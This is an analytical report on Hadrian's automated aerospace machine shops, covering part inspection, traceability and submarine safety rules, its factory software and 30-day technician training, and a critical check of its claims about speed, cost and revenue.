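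Much of this work still involved people in 2026. Hadrian's machining specialists were expected to trace defects to their causes, including vibration, tool wear, heat and gradual drift in dimensions. The July advertisement for a controls engineer described a team developing probing, laser measurement, breakage detection and tool-life tracking. Power says Hadrian already uses the laser, so the team is probably improving and extending a working system.

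### Measuring the finished part

The machine can check a part with its touch probe before unclamping it, but it measures with the same axes that made the part. If an axis travels 80.015 mm when it should travel 80 mm, the holes will be 15 microns too far apart, but the probe will still measure the spacing as 80 mm. The shop therefore needs a separate instrument, usually a CMM.

A CMM needs its own program, which Hadrian's programmers write in PC-DMIS, a commercial package. For the bracket, the program first has the probe touch the top face, a long side and a short side to establish the part's position and orientation. It then sends the probe to several points around the wall of each hole and calculates the circle that fits them best, which gives the hole's diameter and center. The programmer must choose the probe, the fixture, the number of points, and a route that avoids hitting the part.

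The software then compares the results with the drawing. With one uncorrected hole, the report might look like this:

| Feature | Permitted (mm) | Measured (mm) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hole, diameter | 8.000–8.015 | 8.008 | Pass |
| Second hole, diameter | 8.000–8.015 | 7.998 | Fail |
| Distance between holes | 79.980–80.020 | 80.012 | Pass |
| Pocket depth | 11.900–12.100 | 11.995 | Pass |

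The CMM's readings also contain errors. If they can be wrong by 2 microns, the second hole might really be 8.000 mm across, and a hole that measures 8.014 mm might be too big. A cautious shop would accept only readings between 8.002 and 8.013 mm, which leaves the cutting machine even less room for error.

Software can do much of the programming work. Siemens describes how tolerances attached to a CAD model in NX can guide both the machining program and the CMM program. That saves time and prevents copying errors, but it also means that one misreading can affect both programs. If software misreads the upper limit for a hole as 8.051 mm, the machine will aim for the wrong size, and the CMM will pass the result. Inspection can catch the error only if a person or other software reads the drawing again.

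Hadrian appears to have people write or complete many of the programs for its coordinate measuring machines (CMMs), although robots can load the parts and the machines can run without an operator. *CMM Programmer*, a job advertisement that mentions the Arizona factory, sought people to interpret drawings, resolve discrepancies and write PC-DMIS programs for "fully automated CMM cells designed to operate lights-out". They would also help with trial runs of very complex parts, which need special probes and set-ups. According to an earlier advertisement for the same job, Hadrian had software to help with the programming, and a robotic inspection cell, by 2024.

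People also check the results. In 2026, Hadrian advertised for a quality specialist in Arizona to verify reports from coordinate measuring machines, measure parts with hand tools such as micrometers, and inspect surfaces by eye.

### Sending the results back to the machine

A failed measurement is most useful if it improves the next part. The second hole came out 10 microns narrower than the programmer intended, so the cutter's recorded radius needs to be reduced by 5 microns. If brackets wait an hour to be measured, the machine will have cut six more with the same error, and it could have cut dozens if nobody reads the reports until morning.

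Hadrian wants to connect the CMM directly to the cutting machine. In July 2026 it advertised for a controls engineer to "innovate" a feedback loop between them. The earlier version of the advertisement, which seems to date from before July 2025, described the task in almost the same words. A partial version of the loop may exist, since companies often advertise for people to improve what they have, but Hadrian probably had not finished it by mid-2026.

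In the meantime, people pass on at least some of the information. In *Machining Quality Specialist / Inspector*, an older advertisement, the inspector measures the first part made for a new job on the CMM and tells the programmers what to change.

A direct feedback loop from inspection to cutting would need careful rules for when to make corrections. If one hole measures 2 microns too small, the cause may be tool wear, a speck of dirt or an error in the coordinate measuring machine (CMM). Correcting every small deviation would make the parts vary more, so the system should wait for a consistent pattern, which may never appear in an order of five parts.

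### The records that go with the part

Aerospace customers want proof that a part is correct. For a new part, the supplier normally performs a first-article inspection, which checks one of the first pieces against every requirement on the drawing. The supplier numbers each requirement and records the result beside it. The usual standard for this inspection is AS9102, and a broader standard, AS9100, covers the supplier's whole quality system. Neither standard is unusual, and a *CMM Metrology Technician & Programmer* advertisement from another employer, on the NATO Innovation Fund's job board, lists experience with both as essential.

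The customer may also want to trace the metal to the mill that made it. Mills make metal in batches called heats and certify the chemical composition and strength of each one. The heat number is often printed on the bar. When a technician saws the bar into blocks, some blocks lose the number, and machining removes it from the rest. Two aluminum alloys can look identical, and the CMM will not detect a mix-up if blocks are swapped in the rack overnight. The software therefore has to track which bar each block came from until Hadrian's technicians mark the finished part with lasers, ink or epoxy.

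The supplier then sends a certificate stating that the parts meet the order's requirements, often with the measurements and the mill's certificate attached. Preparing these documents by hand is slow. Small shops keep many of the details in PDFs, according to Rudansky and colleagues, and a missing certificate can hold up a finished part. Hadrian's systems already produce much of the information, so assembling it is one of the easier jobs to automate, but in 2026 the quality specialist's duties included generating shipment documents.

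Rudansky and colleagues report that quality control and finishing can take up to 90% of the lead time. They give no source for the figure, but it is plausible for some parts. Five brackets might spend an hour on a cutting machine, then wait days for a coordinate measuring machine (CMM) and spend a week or more at a coating company. If quality control and finishing did take 90% of a 30-day lead time, a factory that eliminated all its other work would save only three days. Hadrian's managers seem to take the problem seriously, since a company advertisement for a CMM programming manager included "ensuring inspection never stalls machining or assembly" among the duties.

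Like programming, first-article inspection adds the most time per part on small orders. A four-hour inspection would add 48 minutes to each of the five brackets.

### What the submarine safety program adds

Hadrian's plant in Alabama is to make submarine parts, some of which will come under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program. The Navy created SUBSAFE in 1963, two months after the USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive with 129 people aboard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who was responsible for the program's technical requirements, described the likely cause to Congress in a 2003 statement. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. A shipyard had tested 145 of them with ultrasound and found 14% substandard, which implied more than 400 bad joints on the whole vessel. The Navy believes at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room.

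SUBSAFE covers the structures, systems and components that keep water out or allow a submarine to return to the surface. It would cover a valve open to the sea, for example, but not a bracket for a bookshelf. Sullivan testified that the United States had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, and only one since, the USS *Scorpion*, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

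The program depends on records of observations, measurements or tests, which the Navy calls objective quality evidence. Examples include weld forms, pressure-test results and assembly records, which the worker signs to certify that the work met the requirements. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine and will not certify work without them, even if the work was done well.

A related program, Level I, controls the metal in certain critical systems. The Navy's supply command explains the rules in *Vendor Information for the Naval Supply Weapons System Support*. The supplier must keep the metal traceable through every operation, including subcontracted ones. If a process such as heat treatment changes the metal's properties, the supplier must test the metal again and give it a new identity. The command considers even a perfectly made part "worthless" if its evidence contains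 an error.

The government also surveys a new supplier's equipment, staff, finances and quality system before awarding a Level I contract. Its inspectors then use special checklists to review and monitor how the supplier works, according to *Navy Special Emphasis Program* (2022), a guide from PDREP, the Pentagon's supplier-quality database. They can also set hold points, where production stops so an inspector can witness a step or check the material.

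Some of these requirements suit Hadrian well. A factory that automatically records every tool, measurement and block of metal should be able to produce better evidence than one that relies on handwritten forms. Others are awkward for a factory that runs at night. A hold point stops the line until an inspector arrives. A signature requires someone who can vouch for the work, and it is not obvious who that should be if a machine cut the part overnight. Software changes may also need review, because an error could affect both the parts and the evidence about them.

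In March 2026 Power said Hadrian would tune Opus to SUBSAFE's requirements, according to Defense One's *Navy bets $900M on automated factories to boost submarine production* (2026). The goal was to automate 80% of the work at the Alabama plant, including welding, inspection and testing. The plant had only just opened and had not yet made its first deliveries.

Submarine parts also need tests that a CMM cannot perform. The CMM measures surfaces, but a casting, forging or weld may have a crack inside, so inspectors look for hidden flaws with ultrasound or other methods. Gecko Robotics, which makes inspection robots and software, announced in October 2026 that it had cut inspection times for forged parts by up to 90%, according to MarineLink's *Gecko Robotics, Anduril to Accelerate American Shipbuilding with Robotics, AI* (2026). This is the company's own figure for its best result, but it suggests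 that this kind of inspection had been much slower than necessary.

### Finishing, rework and rejected parts

The bracket still needs work after it leaves the cutting machine. Its edges may be sharp, and the customer may want a coating to prevent corrosion. Hadrian sends some parts to outside companies for further processing, and its technicians inspect them by eye when they return. Transporting the parts and waiting for another company to process them add to the lead time, and Hadrian's software can do little to speed up the coating itself.

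Coatings can also change a part's dimensions. If a coating adds 5 microns to the wall of a hole, the diameter shrinks by 10 microns. A hole that measured 8.008 mm after machining would then be 7.998 mm, which is too small. The programmer must either make the hole larger before coating or have the coating company plug it. Otherwise, five brackets that passed the CMM could all fail when they return.

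When a part fails inspection, Hadrian's quality specialists write a nonconformance report, which records the defect and the decision about what to do with the part. The 7.998 mm hole is fairly easy to fix, because a technician can remove a little more metal. A hole of 8.020 mm is too big to repair, so the bracket is scrap unless the customer agrees to accept it. Hadrian's technicians do small repairs by hand at a separate rework station. This work is hard to automate because each failed part can need a different repair.

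Scrap is especially disruptive in a small order. If each bracket has a 95% chance of passing, the chance that all five pass is only 77% (0.95⁵). Cutting a sixth raises the chance of getting at least five good ones to 97%, but uses another block and more machine time. Hadrian has not published the share of its parts that pass the first time, so how often it needs the spare is unclear.

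## The software that runs the factory and the workers trained to use it

Parts like the satellite company's brackets can spend far more time waiting between steps than on the cutting machine. Hadrian built its coordinating software, Flow, to shorten those waits and show each worker what to do next.

### From order to shipment

Flow combines two common kinds of factory software. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software records orders, stock and purchases. A manufacturing execution system (MES) sends work to the factory floor and records what happens there. Hadrian's *Senior Engineering Manager, Factory Core* (2026), a July job advertisement, describes a section of Flow that covers the MES, the screens workers use, inventory and the warehouse. This section handles every part the company makes, moves or ships.

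Scheduling is the hardest of these jobs. Work on the brackets can start only when a block of the right alloy, tools with enough life left, a free pallet, a free machine and a trained technician are all available at once. If the reamer won't arrive until Thursday, a good schedule puts another customer's part in Tuesday's slot so the machine doesn't stand idle. Hadrian has not published the rules Flow uses to make such choices.

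Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends startups to engineers, described an early version of Flow, Hadrian's factory software. Flow recorded who was working on which job, which machines were in use and each order's progress, and every employee had it on a tablet or laptop. The newsletter said that parts in ordinary shops often sit for hours between processes. A part that waited four hours at each of six handovers would lose 24 hours, or three eight-hour shifts.

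Flow also turns each order into step-by-step instructions for factory workers and lets customers see what stage their parts have reached, according to Rudansky and colleagues. At many older suppliers, a customer would have to phone or email to find out.

Why You Should Join argues that this lets Hadrian add workers more easily than its competitors. In a traditional shop, everyone has to keep track of everyone else, so the burden grows with the number of pairs, from 45 among ten people to 190 among 20. With Flow, each person only has to look at a tablet. The arithmetic exaggerates the difference, since most shops have a foreman, or a sheet of paper that travels with the job, to do some of the same work. The newsletter also calls Hadrian's abilities unique, but it names Tulip, which sells workflow-tracking software to other manufacturers. Hadrian's real advantage may be that its programmers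 work alongside the technicians and can quickly change a confusing screen.

People still do part of the coordinating. Serendipath's *Master Scheduler, Special Projects*, a listing for a job at Hadrian, calls for at least five years of production planning experience. The duties include finding bottlenecks and matching labor, machines, tooling and material to the plan. Hadrian has also not finished automating the movement of parts between work areas. In August, Hadrian (2026) was hiring its first automation engineer for material flow, who would deploy mobile robots, conveyors and cranes and connect them to the factory software. According to the advertisement, this would turn Hadrian's cells into a factory "instead of a collection of islands".

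### Flow and Opus

Earlier accounts of Hadrian's software mostly discuss Flow, and later ones Opus. The company's web page *What We Build* calls Opus a "full stack, AI-powered platform" and doesn't mention Flow. *Inside Hadrian's $2.4 billion Factory 4* (2026), from the Alabama news site 256 Today, describes Opus as doing everything from reading the design file to inspecting the finished part, including managing the workflow, which is Flow's job.

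Hadrian was still advertising for people to develop Flow in July 2026, so Opus does not appear to have replaced it. Another advertisement, *Tech Lead, Manufacturing Execution System*, calls Flow "FactoryOS" and says it coordinates work across many factories. Neither advertisement mentions Opus. Most likely, Opus is the public name for all of Hadrian's production software, including Flow and the programming tool Copilot, and engineers still use the older names. Hadrian has not confirmed this publicly.

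### Simplify first, then automate

Power described the company's method to Rudansky and colleagues in 2024. Hadrian puts five or six experts together with software engineers who learn the work in detail. They first simplify the task so that a newcomer could learn it in 30 days. The task may take just as long as before, but everyone now does it the same way and in Hadrian's software. The engineers then automate it piece by piece.

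Take the measurement of a cutting tool before it goes into a machine. An expert who sees an odd reading may know at once that there is dirt in the tool holder. In a simplified version, the screen might show the expected length and accept any reading within 0.02 mm of it. If the reading is further off, the technician cleans the holder and measures again, and if the second reading is also wrong, the technician calls for help. Once that procedure works, an engineer can have the instrument send its reading straight to the cutting machine, so nobody has to type it in. (This example is invented, and Hadrian's own procedure may differ.)

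Hadrian's *Capability Development Specialist* works with experts across the factory and documents what they know for training and certification. The *Training Specialist* breaks the work into procedures and tasks and draws up decision trees "rooted in 'if/then' logic".

Power favors this order because he thinks automating an expert's job directly produces a tool that only an expert can use. MSP Manufacturing, the CloudNC customer in Indiana, provides some support for this view, since it lets operators use its programming software only after they have shown they can work without it. MSP's caution may also be justified, because a decision tree covers only the problems somebody thought to include, and experts often can't list everything they notice.

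Hadrian also tried to automate every stage at about the same rate, instead of perfecting one before starting the next. Suppose an order needs ten hours of human work at each of five stages. Automating one stage completely would save ten of the 50 hours, while automating 80% of every stage would save 40. The last ten hours would be the hardest to remove, because they would include awkward clamping jobs, one-off repairs and faults nobody has seen before.

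This is why Hadrian aims to automate 70% to 80% of the factory. For the rest, it writes software that guides a person through the task. Power also asks which processes "can be a spreadsheet the longest", so that engineers don't spend months automating work that a simple tool handles well enough.

The 80% figure has referred to several things. At the Alabama plant, it is a goal for the share of work done by machines. In a 2025 interview summarized by TBPN Digest, it was the share of processes that non-experts could already carry out, which may include processes that aren't automated. Rudansky and colleagues also report the company's claim that its software cuts customers' manual work by 80%. Hadrian has not said whether it counts hours, tasks or parts, or how close each factory is to the target.

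### Who does the work

Hadrian says its recruits have included baristas, copywriters, bus drivers, nurses and Home Depot workers, and that fewer than 10% of its manufacturing team had set foot in a machine shop before their interview. The entry-level job is factory technician, which rotates among five stations that cover the work before and after machining. In December 2024, Hadrian also advertised for technicians to run coordinate measuring machines and inspect parts by hand.

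| Job | Published pay | Experience required |
|---|---|---|
| Factory technician, Los Angeles | $20 an hour | None |
| Factory technician, second shift | $21.70 an hour | None |
| Learning and certification specialist, Mesa | $25–35 an hour | Two years in production or inspection, one leading training |
| Maintenance lead, Torrance | $30–40 an hour | Not given |
| CAM programmer, Torrance | $40–75 an hour | Proven experience programming close-tolerance parts |

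According to Hadrian, every technician started at $20 an hour "regardless of experience", or $41,600 for a full year, plus equity and health insurance. The rate was the same in December 2024 and in a version of the job advertisement updated in the second half of 2026. California has required large fast-food chains to pay at least $20 an hour since April 2024, so the wage alone might not persuade a barista to switch jobs. Pay may be higher at the Alabama plant, where jobs are expected to pay more than $70,000 a year, according to 256 Today. The publication does not say whether that figure is an average or whether it includes engineers and managers.

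If Hadrian filled the second-shift jobs, which run from 3:30 p.m. to midnight, Power's statement that everyone leaves by 5:30 p.m. is out of date for the Los Angeles operation, and the machines would run unattended for about seven and a half hours a night instead of 14.

### What a person can learn in 30 days

Hadrian has not published a curriculum for its 30-day training, but its advertisements for trainers outline how it works. Most of the teaching happens on the shop floor, where experienced technicians help train new ones. Technicians earn a certification for each station. Hadrian's *Production Learning and Certification Specialist* runs quizzes and hands-on assessments, audits whether people follow the procedures, and retrains technicians who return after an absence.

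Retraining matters because the work changes so often. In 2024 Power said that software engineers altered the technicians' workflow "every second day" and that half the tools did not exist yet. A certificate could therefore be out of date within months. Hadrian is also still developing its system for tracking skills and training. Its July job posting *Workforce Systems Engineer* (2026) describes a role designing a "Capability OS" from the ground up, which would link records of each worker's skills to courses, on-the-job training and evaluations.

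The 30-day claim is believable if it means that a newcomer can do useful work at one station. Cutting bars on an automated saw or marking finished parts should not take longer than that to learn. Hadrian requires its trainers to become certified on at least two stations during their first 90 days, which they spend working on the shop floor. Trainers have other duties, so a full-time technician could probably go faster, but the requirement suggests that 30 days is not enough to learn all five stations.

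The claim is wrong if it means that Hadrian can train a machinist in a month. An American machinist's apprenticeship usually takes about four years, or 8,000 hours of paid work, plus classes. Thirty days contain about 170 working hours, or 2% of that. When the company contrasts its training with "years of training" and "a decade", it is comparing training for part of a machinist's job with training for all of it. A fairer comparison is with machine operators, who run programs that others have written. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, operators usually train on the job for between one month and a year, and machinists for more than a year. Hadrian would be at the fast end of the normal range for operators, which is still a good result for close-tolerance aerospace work.

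Experts still do much of a machinist's work, including writing the programs, designing the fixtures and tracing defects to their causes. When the second hole in the bracket comes out too small, a technician can record the failure and perhaps remove a little metal, but someone else has to work out whether the tool, the program or the measurement was at fault. Power said in 2024 that none of the factory roles needed an expert any more, except in operations leadership or "when something goes wrong". By March 2025 he was saying that a fifth of processes still required specialists, according to TBPN Digest. He may have been counting differently, or Hadrian may have taken on harder work. Hadrian has not published how often something goes wrong, so it is unclear how much expertise the factory needs.

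Hadrian's recruitment suggests that it needs a good deal of skilled labor. *CNC Machining Technicians & Operators* (2026), a job advertisement Hadrian posted in April, sought "skilled technicians and operators" to set up and run machines, and its one firm requirement was CNC machining experience. The specialties it listed included five-axis machining and very large machines, where a mistake can ruin an expensive piece of metal, but also tool presetting and sawing, which Hadrian elsewhere gives to beginners. Hadrian has also sought skilled welders. Of the 25 newest openings on a16z's *Careers at Hadrian* in September 2026, only one was for a factory technician. The list shows that the company keeps hiring people it could not train in a month, but it does not show the make-up of the workforce, because a single advertisement can fill many technician jobs.

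Alabama will be a harder test. At the plant's opening, John Phelan, then Secretary of the Navy, said Hadrian's platform lets workers become productive "in 30 days, not years", according to remarks published by the Navy. He was presumably repeating the company's claim, since Defense One quotes Power as saying 30 to 40 days. Phelan also said Alabama's community colleges and its industrial training agency would help with trades training, which suggests the state expects some workers to need more than Hadrian's own course.

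### Wider access or less skill

Hadrian offers factory work to people a traditional shop would be unlikely to hire, and pays them while they learn. Boyle argued in a16z's 2022 investment case that this would give young people meaningful work and a chance to learn machining. Small shops often can't spare anyone to teach an apprentice for four years. Most of Hadrian's recruits would probably have worked outside manufacturing otherwise, so it makes little sense to say the company has taken a machinist's skills away from them.

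Power says that Hadrian is "massively, but not completely, deskilling" the work. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, wrote that numerically controlled machines, the kind Hadrian uses, let managers move the planning of a cut from the machinist to an office and leave a lower-paid worker to tend the machine. Hadrian's division of labor fits that description well, with programmers at up to $75 an hour writing instructions for technicians who start at $20. A journeyman machinist can take the trade to any shop in the country, but a certificate for one of Hadrian's stations may be worth little to an employer that doesn't use Hadrian's software. That would make it harder for a technician to negotiate a raise.

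*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed about 5,000 customer-support agents, some of whom received an AI assistant that suggested replies based on what the best agents did. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced barely improved. Hadrian is attempting something similar, though machining errors are harder to correct than bad replies to customers.

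Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2007) studied factories much more like Hadrian's in *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?* They found that American valve makers that adopted computerized equipment reduced their set-up, cutting and inspection times and made more customized products. The plants also came to need machine operators with more technical and problem-solving skill, the opposite of what Braverman would have predicted. But those operators took on more of the problem-solving, while Hadrian deliberately gives most of it to people other than its operators.

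Much therefore depends on whether technicians can move up. In an older version of the role, Hadrian's *Training Specialist* was to teach them the "hard skills required in aerospace machining" and pick out future trainers, so at least some of them had a route to better work. Hadrian also needs technicians to advance, because its method starts with experts, most of whom learned their trade in the kind of shop the company expects to disappear. The company has not published how many technicians have become programmers or machinists, how long they stay, or what they earn after the first year.

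## What is known about speed, cost and output

Hadrian's software and training are supposed to help it make parts faster and more cheaply than ordinary shops can, and the company has given many figures as evidence. The profile by Rudansky and colleagues collects most of these figures, nearly all of which come from Power or Hadrian. It does not say who gave the two mid-2025 figures below.

| Measure | Hadrian's figure | Comparison | Speaker and date | Published by |
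|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 3–4 times better | "industry standard" | Hadrian, February 2024 | Rudansky and colleagues |
| Machines per worker | 5 or 6 | two workers per machine | Hadrian, February 2024 | Rudansky and colleagues |
| Speed | 10 times faster | competitors | Hadrian, August 2024 | Breaking Defense |
| Cost | half | competitors | Hadrian, August 2024 | Breaking Defense |
| Uptime and labor | 4 times the uptime, 10% of the labor | what is "normally required" | Hadrian, August 2024 | Breaking Defense |
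| Uptime | 75–80% | 30% in aerospace | Power, August 2024 | Rudansky and colleagues |
| Workers' efficiency | 10 times better | American workforce | Power, April 2025 | House Oversight Committee |
| Machines per worker | about 10 | none | mid-2025 | Rudansky and colleagues |
| Output | 10,000 "unique parts" a month | none | mid-2025 | Rudansky and colleagues |
| Efficiency | over 40% better | existing suppliers | Hadrian, by October 2025 | Rudansky and colleagues |
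| Revenue | $3 million in 2023, about $30 million expected in 2024 | none | Hadrian, August 2024 | Rudansky and colleagues; Breaking Defense |

Power made one of these claims under oath, telling a House subcommittee on April 29, 2025, that Hadrian was making the American workforce "ten times more efficient". His opening statement included no figures for uptime, output or revenue. He also said that "100 percent of our work force" had never been inside a factory before joining. That cannot be literally true, because Chris Baker, who runs operations, used to lead production of SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft. Power probably meant new technicians, but the error is a reason to treat his round numbers as approximate.

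Claims of tenfold improvement appear often, but they refer to different things. In February 2024 Hadrian said it was three to four times more efficient than the industry and could become ten times more efficient. Six months later it claimed ten times the speed and a tenth of the labor. The difference reflects either very rapid improvement or a change in what the company was measuring.

### How much faster

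Hadrian has used the phrase "ten times faster" loosely, and it could refer to the cutting, the whole wait for a part, or the customer's finished product. Its most specific claim is that it delivers parts in one to three weeks, while a typical shop takes four to 16 weeks. Delivery would then be four times faster at the low ends of those ranges and 5.3 times faster at the high ends.

Other statements imply different reductions in lead times. Hadrian's goal of cutting them from 20 weeks to three would be a reduction of slightly less than sevenfold. Its 2023 partnership with the defense startup Anduril aimed to cut them by up to half. In August 2026 the company said its software cuts lead times "from months to days", according to The Next Web's *A defence startup that builds AI factories just raised $1.37bn* (2026), which does not specify how many days or which parts.

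The mix of parts a shop makes affects all these comparisons. Hadrian began with aluminum parts in a limited range of shapes, which any shop can make faster than Inconel ones. Outside finishing also limits how much time can be saved, because a ten-week order can't become a one-week order if the coating alone takes a week. A fair test would be to send the same drawing to Hadrian and several other shops and record when each delivered good parts.

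### Person-hours per hour of cutting

If the staffing and uptime claims are both correct, Hadrian would use one twenty-fifth as much labor per hour of cutting as an ordinary shop. An ordinary shop with two people per machine, where each machine cuts 30% of the time, would use 2 ÷ 0.30 = 6.7 person-hours for every hour of cutting. With one person for five machines and 75% uptime, Hadrian would use 0.2 ÷ 0.75 = 0.27 person-hours.

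Both industry baselines come from Hadrian, and the result depends heavily on them. *Lessons from Chris Power*, by Buteau, summarizes a 2024 interview in which Power used a different baseline of one expert per machine, half the labor of the earlier one, and compared it with one worker for four to six machines. The last row below also raises the ordinary shop's uptime to 50%, an invented figure, to show how this affects the result.

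| Ordinary shop | Hadrian | Person-hours per cutting hour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people per machine, 30% uptime | 1 person per 10 machines, 75% uptime | 6.7 against 0.13 | 50-fold |
| 2 people per machine, 30% uptime | 1 person per 5 machines, 75% uptime | 6.7 against 0.27 | 25-fold |
| 1 person per machine, 30% uptime | 1 person per 5 machines, 75% uptime | 3.3 against 0.27 | 12.5-fold |
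| 1 person per machine, 50% uptime | 1 person per 5 machines, 75% uptime | 2.0 against 0.27 | 7.5-fold |

The 50-fold figure is the least reliable. Rudansky and colleagues refer to ten "machines" per operator in one place and ten "robots" in another. If the count includes robot arms, it is not comparable to the earlier count of cutting machines.

It is also unclear which people Hadrian counts. Two people per machine sounds high for operators alone, so that baseline may include everyone in a small shop, including the programmer and the owner. Suppose a Hadrian factory has 50 machines, ten operators, and 20 programmers, engineers and inspectors. Counting only the operators gives one person for every five machines. Counting all 30 people gives 0.8 person-hours per hour of cutting, and the advantage over a shop with two people per machine falls from 25-fold to about eightfold.

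Hadrian's claim of "four times the uptime" can't be measured against a 30% baseline, because that would put its own uptime at 120%. The baseline must be lower, at about 20%. The company has not said what counts as available time. If it means all 24 hours of the day, 30% is 7.2 hours, about what a shop would get by running its machines almost continuously for one eight-hour shift and leaving them idle overnight. Most of Hadrian's advantage would then come from running at night.

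The person-hours would also change, because people are present for only part of the day. Two people working eight hours each would supply 16 person-hours for 7.2 hours of cutting, or 2.2 person-hours per hour of cutting. If Hadrian had one person per five machines on each of two shifts, it would use 3.2 person-hours per machine for 18 hours of cutting, or 0.18 per hour of cutting, about one-twelfth as many.

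Hadrian's uptime figure may also exclude time when a machine has no work. In February 2024 Power expected the Torrance factory to fill up around the end of that year, but by August he was reporting uptime "consistently" around 75% to 80%. The company may instead have installed machines only as orders arrived, which would also explain the high uptime. 256 Today attributed the same range to Hadrian in March 2026, when the company had added a factory in Arizona and was opening one in Alabama.

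Even a well-defined uptime figure doesn't measure part quality. Manufacturers often multiply uptime by the machine's speed relative to plan and by the share of good parts. A machine that runs 75% of the time, at 90% of its planned speed, with 95% good parts, produces about 64% of its potential output of good parts (0.75 × 0.90 × 0.95).

### Why the parts are not 25 times cheaper

Operators' wages are only one of the costs of making a part. Hadrian uses 1/25 as much operator labor as an ordinary shop, and its machines run 2.5 times as much, so the machine cost per part is also lower.

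| Cost | Ordinary shop | Hadrian |
|---|---|---|
| Machine operators | $30 | $1.20 |
| Machines | $15 | $6 |
| Material | $15 | $15 |
| Programming and engineering | $20 | $20 |
| Inspection, finishing and overhead | $20 | $20 |
| Total | $100 | $62.20 |

The part is 38% cheaper. If robots and pallet storage doubled the cost of each machining cell, the machines would cost $12 per part and the saving would shrink to 32%. Removing the operators completely would save only another $1.20. To halve the cost, Hadrian would also have to save on programming and inspection. Its job advertisements show that people still do much of that work.

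So the claim of 40% greater efficiency is more believable than the 25-fold difference might suggest, but it is vague. It could mean that a $100 part now costs $60, or that the same money produces 40% more parts, in which case each costs about $71. Neither matches the "half the cost" figure from August 2024. Rudansky and colleagues also report "a clear path" to a 70% gain within one to two years, but don't explain what would produce it.

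Hadrian could cut its costs without lowering its prices. It does not publish those prices, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of any saving it passes on to customers.

### How many parts, and how much revenue

The output figure of 10,000 "unique parts" a month is hard to interpret. Power normally uses "unique part" to mean a separate design. If Hadrian programmed 10,000 new designs a month at two hours each, it would need 20,000 hours of work a month, or about 118 full-time programmers. Rudansky and colleagues say the company had just over 200 people in mid-2025, though elsewhere they say about 130 in October.

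Repeat orders don't need new programs, but annual revenue of $30 million also fits poorly with 10,000 designs a month. Spread over 120,000 designs a year, it comes to $250 per design, while programming and set-up alone cost $600 in the earlier bracket example. Hadrian more likely meant 10,000 individual pieces, for which $250 each would be reasonable. About 18 machines could cut that many in a month, at an hour per piece and 75% uptime. Revenue may have been higher by mid-2025, which would make 10,000 designs a month more plausible.

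No dollar figure for revenue seems to have been published since the 2024 forecast. In July 2025 Hadrian (2025) announced "10x year-over-year growth" since its previous funding round, but did not say what had grown. Sourcery's *Hadrian Raises $260M Series C* reported this as revenue growth and quoted Power as saying that nobody had ever scaled a manufacturing company so fast. Power told Breaking Defense (2025) that the Torrance factory had scaled in about five quarters "in terms of both revenue and productive output".

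This was most likely the growth from $3 million to roughly $30 million that Hadrian had forecast. A second tenfold increase would have meant about $300 million a year, or up to $1.5 million per employee. Growth from a small base is also weak evidence that a business will last, as Plethora's failure showed.

Revenue per employee is a rough check on the claim of tenfold efficiency. With $30 million in revenue, Hadrian would take in $150,000 per person if it had 200 employees and $231,000 if it had 130. The average for all American machine shops is about $205,000, according to the Mewayz figures. The comparison is somewhat unfair because many Hadrian employees write software and plan new factories, the headcounts date from the year after the revenue, and low prices would make revenue understate output. But even if Hadrian charged half the usual price, adjusting for that would raise its revenue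 per employee to only $300,000 to $460,000, so any tenfold advantage on the factory floor did not yet extend to the company as a whole.

Hadrian raised $1.37 billion in August 2026 at a valuation of almost $8 billion. Axios' *Hadrian raises $1.37B amid surging defense-production demand* reported nearly three million square feet of space, and Manufacturing Dive reported 700 workers, with plans for 2,000 within a year, but neither article gave revenue or output.

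Hadrian now sells factories as well as parts, so growth in its future revenue may not mean that it is making more parts. In March 2026 the Army awarded it a contract for automated manufacturing in Texarkana, Texas, and immediately committed $39.2 million, more than the company's expected revenue for all of 2024. That money could increase revenue sharply before the plant produces anything.

### What the software has to earn back

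Machining is not very profitable. Rudansky and colleagues put the average shop's profit margin at 8% to 12% of revenue, and elsewhere put the industry's net margin at about 8%. They say the best shops average 13.5%. A shop with $30 million in revenue would earn $2.4 million at 8% and about $4 million at 13.5%.

Hadrian also has to pay software engineers out of its revenue. Suppose it employs 50 of them at a total cost of $250,000 each, or $12.5 million a year. (Both numbers are invented.) An ordinary shop with an 8% margin would spend $27.6 million to earn $30 million. To match that margin at ordinary prices, Hadrian would have to keep its other costs to $15.1 million, 45% less than the ordinary shop spends. With revenue of $300 million and the same 50 engineers, its other costs would have to be only 4.5% lower than an ordinary shop's. This is the best argument for growing quickly, though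 more factories will probably need more engineers.

Some aerospace suppliers, such as TransDigm, HEICO and AMETEK, earn much more, with margins of 24% to 46% before interest, tax and depreciation. But companies like these often own the designs of their parts and sell replacements for years, which lets them charge well above cost. Hadrian mostly makes parts that its customers designed, so it would need lower operating costs to earn a high margin. If it also wants to charge less than other shops, the savings from its software would have to cover the discount too.

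### Evidence from customers and the government

The best commercial evidence for Hadrian is repeat business, though this too is Power's own account. He told Breaking Defense in 2024 that 80% of revenue came from production contracts lasting three to seven years, and that customers usually awarded large ones after trying the company once or twice. If he is right, customers committed to years of work with Hadrian after their engineers had inspected its parts.

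Those contracts could not yet show that Hadrian performs well over several years, because it had only begun selling in earnest in early 2023. Three-year contracts from that period should now be coming up for renewal, and the renewal rate would be informative but not conclusive. Power has said that moving work away from a supplier of 30 years is painful, "even if they're doing a terrible job". That difficulty makes a newcomer's first contract more impressive than its renewal. A prime whose old supplier is closing may also choose Hadrian for its capacity, whether or not Hadrian is ten times faster.

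Customers' public statements are encouraging but mostly about the future. Lockheed Martin (2025) announced a memorandum of understanding for Hadrian to put a machining and inspection cell in one of its missile plants. Tom Carrubba, a Lockheed production executive, called the project "a key enabler" for increasing output. The announcement includes no measurements from parts Hadrian had already made.

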